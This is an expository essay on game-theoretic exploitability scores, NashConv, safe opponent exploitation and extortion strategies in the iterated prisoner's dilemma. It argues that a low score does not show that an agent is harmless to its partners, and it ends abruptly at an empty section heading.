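# Why exploitability scores do not measure the harm an agent inflicts on others

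## What an exploitability score computes

An exploitability score measures how much an agent stands to lose to an opponent that plays the best possible reply to it. An agent that scores close to zero stands to lose little even to that opponent, but the score does not measure how other agents fare when they deal with it.

The score comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Researchers use it as a standard test of the quality of game-playing programs, especially for poker. In computer security, "exploitability" has a different meaning, which is whether an attacker can make use of a software flaw. However, *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) applies the game-theoretic score to contests between attackers and defenders.

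### Games, payoffs and best responses

A game, in the technical sense, has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that the player wants to be large. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may be random. In rock-paper-scissors, "always play rock" is a strategy, and so is "play each action with probability one third". A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player. A partner here means any other agent in the interaction, whether a rival, a counterparty or an ally.

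In a two-player zero-sum game, the two payoffs always add up to zero, so one player gains exactly what the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum if a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not add up to zero, so the players can gain together or lose together. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, classifies every market and every system whose agents have separate owners as general-sum. The best-known general-sum game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In his version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0.

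A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against the others' fixed strategies. Paper is the best response to a player who always plays rock. Defecting is the best response to a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, because it earns 5 instead of 3. A best response is defined only by the responder's own payoff, so any effect on the partner is a by-product. It also never needs to be random. A player's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from its own actions, so always playing the best action does at least as well as any mixture.

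A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium when every player is playing a best response to the others, so no player can gain by switching alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. A player who alone switches to cooperation drops from a payoff of 1 to 0. Both players would do better under mutual cooperation, so an equilibrium is not necessarily a good result. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random.

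A player's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Each strategy has a lowest payoff it could bring, and the security level is the highest of these. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lowest payoff is 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so the security level is 1.

### The score in a two-player zero-sum game

The minimax theorem makes a clean score possible in two-player zero-sum games. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the highest payoff one player can guarantee itself in such a game equals the lowest payoff the other can hold it to. This number is the value of the game, v. It is the player's security level and also its payoff at any Nash equilibrium.

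Exploitability is the distance by which a strategy falls short of it. Write p for the agent's strategy, q for the opponent's, and u(p, q) for the agent's expected payoff. Then, as Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, sets out the traditional definition,

e(p) = v − min over q of u(p, q).

The minimum is the agent's payoff against a best-responding opponent, because in a zero-sum game an opponent that maximises its own payoff minimises the agent's. The score is never negative, and it is zero exactly when p is an equilibrium strategy. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) describes the same quantity from the opponent's side, as the extra payoff above equilibrium that the opponent can obtain by countering the agent. The two versions agree because whatever the opponent gains, the agent loses.

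Suppose an agent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock with probability a, paper with probability b and scissors with probability c. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so an opponent who plays paper expects a − c per round. An opponent who plays scissors expects b − a, and one who plays rock expects c − b. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0 and the agent's exploitability is the largest of these three numbers.

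Against the uniform strategy, rock, paper and scissors each earn 0 on average, so its score is 0. Against always-rock, paper earns 1, so the score is 1, the worst possible. Strategies between these extremes score between 0 and 1. An agent that plays 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors scores 0.4, because it loses an average of 0.4 per round to an opponent that always plays rock. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) includes this agent in a test population of 43 programs, most of them entries in competitions from the early 2000s. Matches in the paper run for 1,000 rounds, so always-rock has an exploitability score of 1,000 per match.

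NashConv scores a whole strategy profile rather than a single strategy. It is the sum, over all players, of what each could gain by switching alone to a best response. If both players in rock-paper-scissors play uniformly, nobody can gain and NashConv is 0. If both always play rock, they tie, but each could earn 1 by switching alone to paper, so NashConv is 2. If one player always plays rock and the other plays uniformly, the rock player has nothing to gain, since every action earns 0 on average against uniform play, but the uniform player could earn 1 by switching to paper. NashConv is then 1, all of it from the uniform player's possible gain, even though the weakness is in the rock player's strategy.

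In any two-player zero-sum game, NashConv equals e(p) + e(q), because the players' current payoffs cancel in the sum, and so does the game's value, v. As Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*, an evaluator can therefore compute NashConv for a profile without first solving the game to find v.

Timbers and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a reproduction study built on a widely used library of games, does the same. Under this convention, always-rock paired with a uniform player scores one half, although always-rock by itself scores 1. The two scores agree when both players use the same strategy, as in Caen and colleagues' use of the measure, because NashConv is then exactly twice the strategy's own exploitability.

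### From a frozen agent to a number

The evaluator first freezes the agent, so its strategy stays fixed for the whole test and it learns nothing from its opponent. This leaves the opponent as the only decision-maker, with the agent as part of the environment, like the shuffle of the cards. The evaluator then looks for the opponent strategy that earns the most in that environment. This opponent, called the exploiter, has a single objective, which is its own payoff. The exploitability score is the value of the game minus the agent's expected payoff against the exploiter.

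When the game is small enough, a program can find the exploiter exactly by working through every position. Leduc poker, a common test case with six cards and two betting rounds, has 936 information sets, which are the situations a player can tell apart from what it has seen. Computing an exact best response in Leduc takes about 30 microseconds, according to Timbers and colleagues. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports exact scores for much larger games, with up to about 27 million information states.

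The exact method is impractical for very large games. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has on the order of 10^160 decision points, too many for any computer to visit. Researchers usually train an exploiter instead. Yu and colleagues do this for Battleship, liar's dice and a version of no-limit hold'em with a restricted set of bets, giving a learning program the same 10,000 updates against each frozen agent they compare.

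A trained exploiter yields only a lower bound on the true score. The true best response holds the agent to a payoff at least as low as the trained strategy r does, so v − u(p, r) is at most e(p). If the exploiter wins heavily, the agent is certainly exploitable by at least that much, but if it wins little, either the agent may be sound or the exploiter may be poor.

A trained exploiter's winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability, and the bound can be loose. Timbers and colleagues tested their trained exploiter on deliberately foolish poker strategies whose exploitability they could work out analytically. Against a strategy that always calls, it won 1.61 of a possible 2.33 big blinds per game, or 69% (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet). Local best response, an older method that looks only a short way ahead and relies on a hand-written poker heuristic, won 2.31. Against an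 agent that acts at random, the trained exploiter did better, winning 8.71 of a possible 8.80 while the older method won 5.69. Since neither exploiter is always better, it makes sense to run several and keep the largest figure. Lanctot and colleagues did roughly that for their rock-paper-scissors programs. They trained eight learning agents against each program and took the best result, which averaged 420 points per 1,000 rounds. The most successful exploiter already in the population averaged 316. Both figures are approximations, and the second, which takes less computation, is about a quarter lower.

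The exploiter did worse in chess. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program, and tested the exploiter against successive snapshots of it. The exploiter beat an early snapshot but could not beat later ones. They suspect that it never got a first win against them and so had nothing to learn from. The chess agent could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess program, which suggests that the exploiter failed because of its own limitations, not because the agent played perfectly.

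The same method was very successful in Go. The agent's network beat two established Go programs in every game, but the exploiter learned to beat the agent by steering play towards final positions that the agent misjudged under the computer's scoring rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for the agent. An agent can therefore have a strong record against ordinary opponents and still score very badly on exploitability. The score also does not measure how hard the weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues note that a chess program that loses only to one very hard-to-find line is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns.

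Sampling adds an error in the opposite direction. Evaluators estimate payoffs from a finite number of games, and the largest of many noisy averages tends to be too high. In the experiments of Lanctot and colleagues, the uniform player, whose true exploitability is zero, scored about 9 points per 1,000 rounds. The lower bound holds for expected payoffs, but measured payoffs can violate it slightly.

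### Outside zero-sum games

There is no agreed exploitability score for a single agent in a general-sum game. Ganzfried notes that the traditional definition covers only two-player zero-sum games, and neither of its two ingredients carries over to general-sum games.

A general-sum game may have no single value against which to measure a player's shortfall, because its equilibria can give that player different payoffs. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two people who want to spend the evening together, one preferring the opera and the other football. One equilibrium gives them payoffs of 2 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 2. In a third, both randomise and often miss each other, and each gets two thirds.

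An exploitability score also depends on the choice of opponent. In a zero-sum game, the opponent that does best for itself is also the worst one for the agent. In other games, these can be different opponents. In the stag hunt, again with Garrido-Merchán's numbers, two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each. A hunter who goes for the hare gets 3 regardless, and one who goes for the stag alone gets 1. Hunting hare guarantees 3, so the security level is 3. If an agent always hunts stag, the other hunter's best response is to hunt stag too, which leaves the agent with 4, one more than its security level. The agent does worst when the other hunter goes for the hare, which leaves it with 1. Its payoff against a best-responding opponent is therefore 3 higher than its worst-case payoff.

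Outside two-player zero-sum games, the score can be read in two ways. The first, the shortfall from the security level, is the security level minus the lowest payoff that the agent's strategy could bring. It needs no assumption about the partner, and in a two-player zero-sum game it equals e(p). The second, the NashConv of a profile, adds up what each player could gain by switching strategy alone, so it is defined only once the partners' strategies are specified. Here are both measures for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, calculated from the payoffs above.

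| Game | Agent plays | Partner plays | Agent's shortfall from its security level | NashConv of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperate | cooperate | 1 | 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperate | defect | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | defect | defect | 0 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | stag | stag | 2 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | stag | hare | 2 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | hare | hare | 0 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, an agent that always hunts stag guarantees itself two points less than it could, yet the profile in which both players hunt stag has a NashConv of zero, the best possible score. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest, and therefore worst, NashConv, even though it gives the two players their highest combined payoff.

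Researchers also use these terms inconsistently. Some papers, such as *ApproxED* (2023), apply "exploitability" to whole strategy profiles in general games, measuring how much players can gain when each switches strategy while the others keep theirs. *Preference-CFR* (2024) uses "exploitability" for two players and "NashConv" for more. Ganzfried takes the largest gain of any one player instead of adding up the gains, as do Li and Huang (2026) in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, who call it the best-response gap. For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the largest gain is 2 and NashConv is 4.

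Adding up the players' possible gains, as NashConv does, or taking only the largest can change how two profiles compare, as well as the scale of the score. Li and Huang construct a small game in which the first player either stops and wins 1 from the second, or continues and lets the second choose between a tie and winning 1. If the first player continues and the second chooses the tie, each could gain 1 by switching alone, so NashConv is 2 and the largest single gain is 1. If the second player takes the win instead, it has nothing left to gain, but the first could stop and win 1 rather than lose 1, a gain of 2. NashConv is still 2, but the largest single gain has doubled.

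With three or more players, NashConv also misses the harm that opponents can do by changing strategy together. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, illustrate this with a game in which one player either relaxes or defends, while two others each attack either that player or one another. Say that an unanswered attack moves an amount β from victim to attacker. If the first player relaxes and the other two attack each other, their attacks cancel and everybody gets 0. An attacker that turned on the relaxed player alone would gain nothing, since it would win β from that player and lose β to the other attacker. The profile is a Nash equilibrium, and its NashConv is zero. But if both attackers turn at once, the relaxed player loses 2β, where defending would have guaranteed it 0. Its strategy was therefore 2β short of the security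 level even at the equilibrium, but NashConv does not measure this shortfall because it is computed from deviations by one player at a time.

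## Why a low score can look like proof of harmlessness

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent with zero exploitability has the best guarantee available. Game theorists call its strategy minimax because it minimises the most that the opponent can win.

An agent can work out a minimax strategy from the rules of the game alone, without any data on its opponent or guesses about the opponent's habits, so the strategy isn't aimed at any particular opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax player picks each move with equal probability, whether it faces a champion or a beginner who always picks rock, and on average it wins nothing from either. An exploiting agent instead models its opponent from past play and looks for the strategy that earns the most against that model. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) gives the example of an opponent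 who has played rock a thousand times in a row, against whom it seems sensible to play paper more than a third of the time. The minimax player has the lower exploitability score of the two agents, and it also doesn't take advantage of the beginner.

### The case for the score

Exploitability also avoids a weakness of ordinary testing, where an agent can do well against fixed opponents by learning their particular mistakes. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used language models to write game-playing programs and warned that static opponents could lead to programs tuned to those opponents' flaws. Their system therefore waits until the candidates' results against the current opponent have settled, then freezes the best candidate and makes it the next opponent.

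*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) provides a clear example of the problem. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players need each other's support to make progress, but only one can win outright. In the no-press version, they can communicate only through their moves.

The Facebook researchers trained a network to imitate human players and built two agents on top of it. BRBot picks the move that does best if everyone else plays like the network. SearchBot computes an approximate equilibrium for the current turn and plays its own part of that equilibrium. The seven players' scores in each game add up to 100%, so an even share is about 14.3%. Against six copies of the imitation network, BRBot scored 69.3% and SearchBot 52.7%, and BRBot also outscored SearchBot against two older bots.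 But a single BRBot among six SearchBots scored only 11.1%, while a single SearchBot among six BRBots scored 17.2%. An evaluator who tested only against the weaker bots would have preferred BRBot, even though it does worse than SearchBot when the two play each other.

SearchBot also did well against people. In 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, it averaged 26.6% and ranked 17th out of 901 players. Gray and colleagues regard performance among human players as the most important measure, but they also measure exploitability because the other players may adapt. People may copy a very strong bot's style, and as the style spreads, others may look for ways to beat it, so a highly exploitable bot could do well at first but badly later.

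"Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search" defines exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players. SearchBot takes at least a minute per turn, which is too slow for training an exploiter against it, so the researchers trained a faster network to imitate SearchBot and trained the exploiter against that network. The exploiter scored at least 42% against six copies of the SearchBot imitation, compared with at least 54% against the network that imitates humans.

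The top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention also played, one at a time, against six copies of a bot. Over 35 games per bot, they averaged 39.1% against DipNet, an older bot, 22.5% against the human-imitating network and 5.7% against SearchBot. They played SearchBot last, so any benefit from practice should have been greatest there. These results are good evidence that SearchBot is harder to exploit than the other two, but weaker evidence that it has no serious flaws, because the sample is small and a trained exploiter might find weaknesses that two people missed.

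These tests address a concern about the bot's own future results. Gray and colleagues do not claim that a less exploitable bot is better for the other players, and their figures don't support that claim. Since scores add up to 100%, the people who met SearchBot online averaged about 12.2% each, below an even share. The experts' score of 5.7% is evidence that SearchBot resists exploitation, but it is also a poor result for its opponents, at less than half an even share.

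Research on cooperation offers a stronger link between resisting exploitation and the good of others. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates rewards its partners for defecting. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using three repeated games. One was a prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the actions, so that the models could not just recall the well-known game. In the other two, players divided items. The researchers trained language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns more reward, and rewarded each model only for its own payoff. The models became greedy in all three games. They could then exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that cooperated too readily when it ran with little reasoning.

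Piche and colleagues then used a different training method, which produced models that cooperate with cooperative partners and punish greedy ones. A learner that trained against a frozen copy of such a model failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. In this case, robustness also benefits the partner, because it makes mutual cooperation the partner's best option.

An agent can be robust without cooperating. One that always defects is hard to exploit, and Piche and colleagues treat high collective payoffs and robustness as separate goals. The threat of punishment that sustains a fair arrangement can also keep a partner in an unfair one.

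### What "safe" and "robust" refer to

None of these researchers concludes from a low exploitability score that an agent is harmless to others, and no well-known paper appears to argue this outright. The nearest case is a proposed audit of pricing algorithms, which clears a seller of collusion if other pricing rules would not have earned it much more. But the field's vocabulary, especially the word "safe," makes it easy to misread a low score as proof of harmlessness.

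Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, showed how an agent can profit from an opponent's mistakes without putting its own guarantee at risk. In this literature, an algorithm is safe if the agent's expected payoff over the match is at least the game's value per round, even against the worst possible opponent. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe the aim as guaranteeing "at least the value of the game in expectation for themselves". This definition covers only the agent's own payoff and puts no limit on what the opponent loses.

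Safe exploitation is possible only if the opponent gives what Ganzfried and Sandholm call gifts. A gift is a strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent. A best response would limit that equilibrium strategy to exactly the game's value, so any worse reply gives the agent a surplus that it can safely risk later.

An opponent can play badly without giving the agent a gift. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock is a terrible strategy, but it breaks even on average against uniform random play. Uniform play is the agent's only equilibrium strategy, so the agent gains no surplus. If the agent plays paper more often to exploit the opponent, it becomes vulnerable to scissors and has no surplus to cover the possible loss. Safe exploitation is therefore impossible in this game, even against an opponent with the worst possible exploitability score.

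A small change to rock-paper-scissors lets an agent exploit its opponent safely. Suppose the opponent has a fourth action, forfeit, which always loses 1. The game's value is still 0, and uniform play is still the agent's only equilibrium strategy. If the opponent forfeits in the first round, the agent is 1 ahead of the game's value. If the agent's model then predicts rock, the agent can play paper in the second round. At worst, the opponent plays scissors and wins 1 back, which leaves the agent with 0 over the two rounds, as the value guarantees. If the opponent does play rock, it has lost both rounds to an agent that was safe throughout, and the agent is 2 ahead and can risk more in later rounds.

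One of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms works much like this. It plays an equilibrium strategy and keeps a running total of the gifts. When the total is large enough to cover the risk, it switches to a best response to its model of the opponent. The safety condition limits only the risk to the agent's own payoff. Within that limit, the agent tries to maximize that payoff, which in a zero-sum game means making the opponent lose as much as possible.

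Later work changes the guaranteed minimum, but it is still a minimum on the agent's own payoff. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) sets it at the worst-case payoff of a starting strategy, minus a fixed budget. Every strategy the agent uses must meet this minimum, including those it plays only to learn about the opponent.

Jeary and Turrini call a strategy "prime-safe" if its worst-case payoff is no lower than that of the starting strategy. They use this baseline because exact equilibria are infeasible to compute in games as large as no-limit Texas hold'em. A prime-safe strategy can still be highly exploitable. If an agent starts from always-rock in rock-paper-scissors, the worst case is −1, the lowest payoff in the game, so every strategy is prime-safe.

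"Robust" also describes a benefit to the agent. Ganzfried and Sun call an exploiting agent robust if it does not lose much when its model of the opponent is wrong. The model may rest on too few observations, or the opponent may change its strategy, perhaps after playing cautiously at first to mislead the agent. They discuss an earlier remedy, the restricted Nash response, which prepares the agent for an opponent that follows the model with a high probability, typically 0.95 or 0.99, and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. The resulting strategy can win about as much as a full best response while being much less exploitable. If the model is right, the opponent can therefore lose about as much to the robust agent as to one that plays a full best response. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) applies the word to exploitation itself, contrasting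 research on "strategic safety" with research on "robust exploitation".

### Carrying the score beyond its purpose

In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent's payoff determines the opponent's, so one number describes both. Researchers have extended worst-case guarantees to general-sum games, where the agent's payoff no longer determines the opponent's. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* proposes a method for responding to a prediction of the opponent's behaviour. The agent sets a safety margin according to how much risk it will accept, and the method balances the gain from a correct prediction against the agent's worst-case payoff.

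This is a reasonable way to limit the agent's risk, but it does not limit the partner's. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects has no shortfall from its security level, so it is perfectly safe by the worst-case measure, but a partner that cooperates with it gets nothing. Piche and colleagues mention a real case in which web crawlers competing to download training data accidentally took down some small code-hosting sites with their traffic. The sites were not competitors, and the damage to them did not depend on whether one crawler could have exploited another.

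Gray and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind earlier game-playing programs does not carry over to games that mix cooperation and competition. SearchBot's search method, regret matching, converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and a few other special cases, but in general it reaches only a weaker equilibrium. The case for using it in Diplomacy is therefore based on SearchBot's results rather than a theorem.

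Readers can also treat a single score as a general grade. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark based on Street Fighter and similar video games, reports exploitability together with Elo ratings, which summarise an agent's results against other agents. The paper describes the search for non-exploitable strategies as "a reasonable pursuit", which is true for a contest with one winner and one loser.

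Even in such contests, exploitability measures only part of an agent's quality. Davis (2015), in a thesis on imperfect-information games, objects that it ignores how likely the worst case is. He also cites extensive evidence that it can correlate poorly with results in one-on-one play. If exploitability can be an unreliable measure of the agent's own results, it is even less reliable for its partners' results.

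### Losses to an agent that targets nobody

Descriptions of equilibrium play can give the impression that it does not harm opponents. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls an equilibrium strategy overly conservative against weak opponents "because it does not actively exploit their weaknesses". This criticism is about the profit the agent misses. Weak opponents can still lose, because some mistakes reduce their payoff even against an agent that does not try to exploit them.

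*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives a formula that helps separate the two kinds of mistake. The most an agent could gain from a fixed opponent is its payoff from a best response to that opponent, minus the value of the game. Equilibrium play gives up at most this amount, and sometimes none of it. In the version of rock-paper-scissors with the forfeit action, the possible gain is 1 against both an opponent who always plays rock and one who always forfeits. The uniform player's exploitability is zero whichever opponent it faces, but on average it wins nothing from the rock player and the full 1 from the player who forfeits. Against an opponent who tosses a coin to choose between rock and forfeit, the uniform player wins one half per round on average, while an agent that always played paper would win 1.

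Programs that aim to play as close to equilibrium as possible can also beat strong human players. Jeary and Turrini cite Libratus, which used this game-theoretic approach to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent's exploitability limits how much its opponent can win. How much the opponent can lose depends on the opponent's own strategy. An opponent that plays an equilibrium strategy gets at least its value of the game in expectation against any agent, but one that plays badly can get less, even against an agent whose exploitability is zero.

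## What the score leaves out about the partner

A short calculation shows how the agent's exploitability and the partner's own mistakes combine to determine what the partner loses.

### The partner's loss in a zero-sum game

A loss has to be measured from a baseline, the comparison case. The obvious baseline in a zero-sum game is the partner's share of the game's value, which it gets when both players play equilibrium strategies. If the agent's value is v, the partner's share is −v. With the agent playing p and the partner playing q, the partner's payoff is −u(p, q), so its loss is

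L = u(p, q) − v.

A best-responding partner would get −v + e(p), which is its share of the value plus everything the agent's exploitability offers. Let m be the size of the partner's mistake, meaning the best-response payoff minus the payoff it actually gets. Then m = −v + e(p) + u(p, q), and subtracting e(p) from both sides gives

L = m − e(p).

The mistake m is never negative, so the partner's loss is at least −e(p), which means the partner can gain at most e(p). A low score therefore limits the partner's gain but not the partner's loss. The maximum loss depends on how bad the partner's worst available reply is, which the score does not measure.

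The agent from earlier, which plays 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors, has an exploitability of 0.4. A partner who always plays rock makes no mistake and gains 0.4 per round. A partner who always plays scissors breaks even, because their mistake of 0.4 cancels the agent's exploitability. A partner who always plays paper loses 0.4 per round when they could have gained 0.4, so their mistake is 0.8.

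An exploitability test searches for the partner who makes no mistakes (m = 0), so it measures the case in which the partner's loss is smallest. Partners who make large mistakes do not affect the score.

This problem is not visible in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes that people who play the game competitively have biases that others can exploit. But against a uniform player, m is always zero, so these biases do not lower their expected payoff.

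In the version with the forfeit action, the partner can make a mistake that lowers its own payoff. A partner who forfeits against the uniform agent has m = 1 and e(p) = 0, so it loses 1 per round.

An agent that always plays rock has the worst possible exploitability, 1, and an agent that plays uniformly has the best, 0. Both take 1 per round from a partner who forfeits, so the difference in their scores doesn't reflect the harm to this partner. The partner's mistake is 2 against always-rock, where it could have won 1 by playing paper, and 1 against uniform play, where it could only have broken even.

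When e(p) is zero, the partner's own mistake, m, arithmetically accounts for the whole loss. But m is the distance from the best reply to this particular agent, and a beginner may have no way of knowing that reply. The agent can also affect the size of the mistake if the partner is still learning and the agent's moves mislead it.

### A weak player that beat a strong one

High exploitability doesn't make an agent harmless either. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, a Go program playing at superhuman strength. These adversaries won more than 97% of the games by drawing KataGo into serious blunders. They didn't play Go well, and human amateurs could easily beat them.

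If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0.5. If amateurs beat the adversary almost every time, its exploitability is close to 0.5, the worst possible. Yet KataGo, as its partner, scores less than 0.03 per game, more than 0.47 below the value of the game. The adversary's high exploitability correctly indicates that its general play is weak, but an evaluator who inferred that it was also weak against KataGo would be wrong.

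The roles can also be swapped so that KataGo is the agent being scored. Its exploitability is at least 0.47, because the adversary wins 97% of games against it, 0.47 more than an even share. A person who loses every game to KataGo still loses their full share of 0.5. This person's mistake is at least 0.97, because the adversary's strategy would have won 97% of the games, but finding that strategy took a dedicated search.

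Wang and colleagues found that the attack on KataGo also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist it. An agent that is weak against most partners can therefore do great harm to a whole group of partners that share a flaw.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The identity L = m − e(p) holds only in a zero-sum game. In a general-sum game, a partner can make no mistakes and still get much less than the agent.

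The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the clearest example. In each round, as in the single game, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The players meet indefinitely, and each player's overall payoff is the limit of its average payoff per round as the number of rounds grows. The security level is still 1.

In 2012 the physicist Freeman Dyson and the computer scientist William Press described a family of strategies that surprised researchers in this heavily studied game. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two payoffs, whatever the other does. They called these zero-determinant strategies, after the matrix calculation in their proof. The extortion strategies among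 them hold the player's surplus, its payoff above the mutual-defection payoff of 1, at a fixed multiple of the partner's surplus:

agent's payoff − 1 = χ × (partner's payoff − 1).

The multiple χ is the extortion factor. The strategy needs to remember only the previous round. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wang and Lin, 2017) gives an example with a factor of 3. In it, the strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 if it alone cooperated, 7/26 if it alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection.

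The original proof uses determinants, but Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give an elementary one. For this strategy, it comes down to counting switches. Over a long match, the extortioner must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, give or take one. Write CC for the fraction of rounds in which both cooperate, CD for the fraction in which only the extortioner cooperates, and DC for the fraction in which only the partner does. The extortioner abandons cooperation with probability 2/13 after CC and 1/2 after CD, and it returns to cooperation with probability 7/26 after DC. Setting the two kinds of switch equal and multiplying by 26 gives

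4 CC + 13 CD = 7 DC.

The extortioner's surplus is 2 CC − CD + 4 DC, and the partner's is 2 CC + 4 CD − DC. Subtracting three times the partner's surplus from the extortioner's gives 7 DC − 4 CC − 13 CD, which the switching rule makes zero. The extortioner's surplus is therefore exactly three times the partner's, whatever strategy the partner uses.

If the partner always cooperates, CD is zero and 4 CC = 7 DC, so both cooperate in 7/11 of the rounds and the extortioner defects alone in the other 4/11. The partner gets 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. The extortioner gets the same 21/11 plus 5 × 4/11, which is 41/11, or about 3.73. The partner's surplus is 10/11 and the extortioner's is 30/11.

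*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2013) gives general formulas for the highest payoffs the two players can reach when the extortion factor is χ. The partner gets (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ), and the extortioner gets (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ). When χ is 1, both get 3. When χ is 10, the partner gets about 1.31 and the extortioner about 4.13. As χ grows, the partner's payoff falls towards 1, which is what it would get from mutual defection.

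Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund point out that full cooperation is a best response to an extortioner. Whenever the partner raises its own surplus, the extortioner's rises three times as much. If the partner never cooperates, both get 1. Compared with full cooperation, this lowers the extortioner's payoff by 2.73 per round and the partner's by 0.91. A partner that keeps adjusting its strategy to improve its own payoff ends up cooperating fully. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) proves that this can hold even when players give less weight to future payoffs.

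### One score, three different results

Wang and Lin call a strategy invincible if its long-run payoff is never lower than its partner's. They prove that all extortion strategies are invincible, as are always-defect and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat is an extortion strategy with an extortion factor of 1, so the two players always end up with equal payoffs.

Every invincible strategy also has zero shortfall from the security level. The players' payoffs add up to 2 after mutual defection, 5 when one player defects alone and 6 after mutual cooperation. Their average payoffs therefore add up to at least 2, so a player who never gets the smaller share averages at least 1, which is the security level. Always-defect, the extortioner and tit-for-tat all get a perfect score on the worst-case measure.

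The table compares these three strategies with always-cooperate, which has a shortfall of 1, as in the single game. The last column gives each strategy's NashConv when its partner always cooperates.

| Agent's strategy | Agent's shortfall from its security level | Payoff of a best-responding partner | Payoff of a partner who always cooperates | NashConv with that cooperating partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
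| Always defect | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Extortion, factor 3 | 0 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.27 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

A best-responding partner gets 1, 1.91 or 3 from agents with identical exploitability scores, and it gets even more from the only agent with a bad score. The partner that gets 1.91 is facing the extortioner, and no mistake of its own explains the difference. Whether it has lost anything depends on the baseline, because its payoff is 1.09 below the payoff from mutual cooperation but 0.91 above its security level.

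When the extortioner meets a cooperator, NashConv is positive only because the extortioner could gain by switching strategies, not because the cooperator is harmed. The extortioner would get 5 instead of 41/11 by always defecting, a gain of 14/11, or about 1.27. The cooperator is already playing a best response, so it adds nothing to NashConv.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund expect extortioners to be tempted to switch to always defecting once their partners have learned to cooperate. If an extortioner switches, its NashConv improves from 1.27 to 1, and the partner's payoff drops from 1.91 to 0. Tit-for-tat, which gives the same partner 3, has a worse NashConv than either strategy. An evaluator who used NashConv to choose the kindest of these agents for a cooperative partner would pick the one that always defects.

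### Whether extortion lasts

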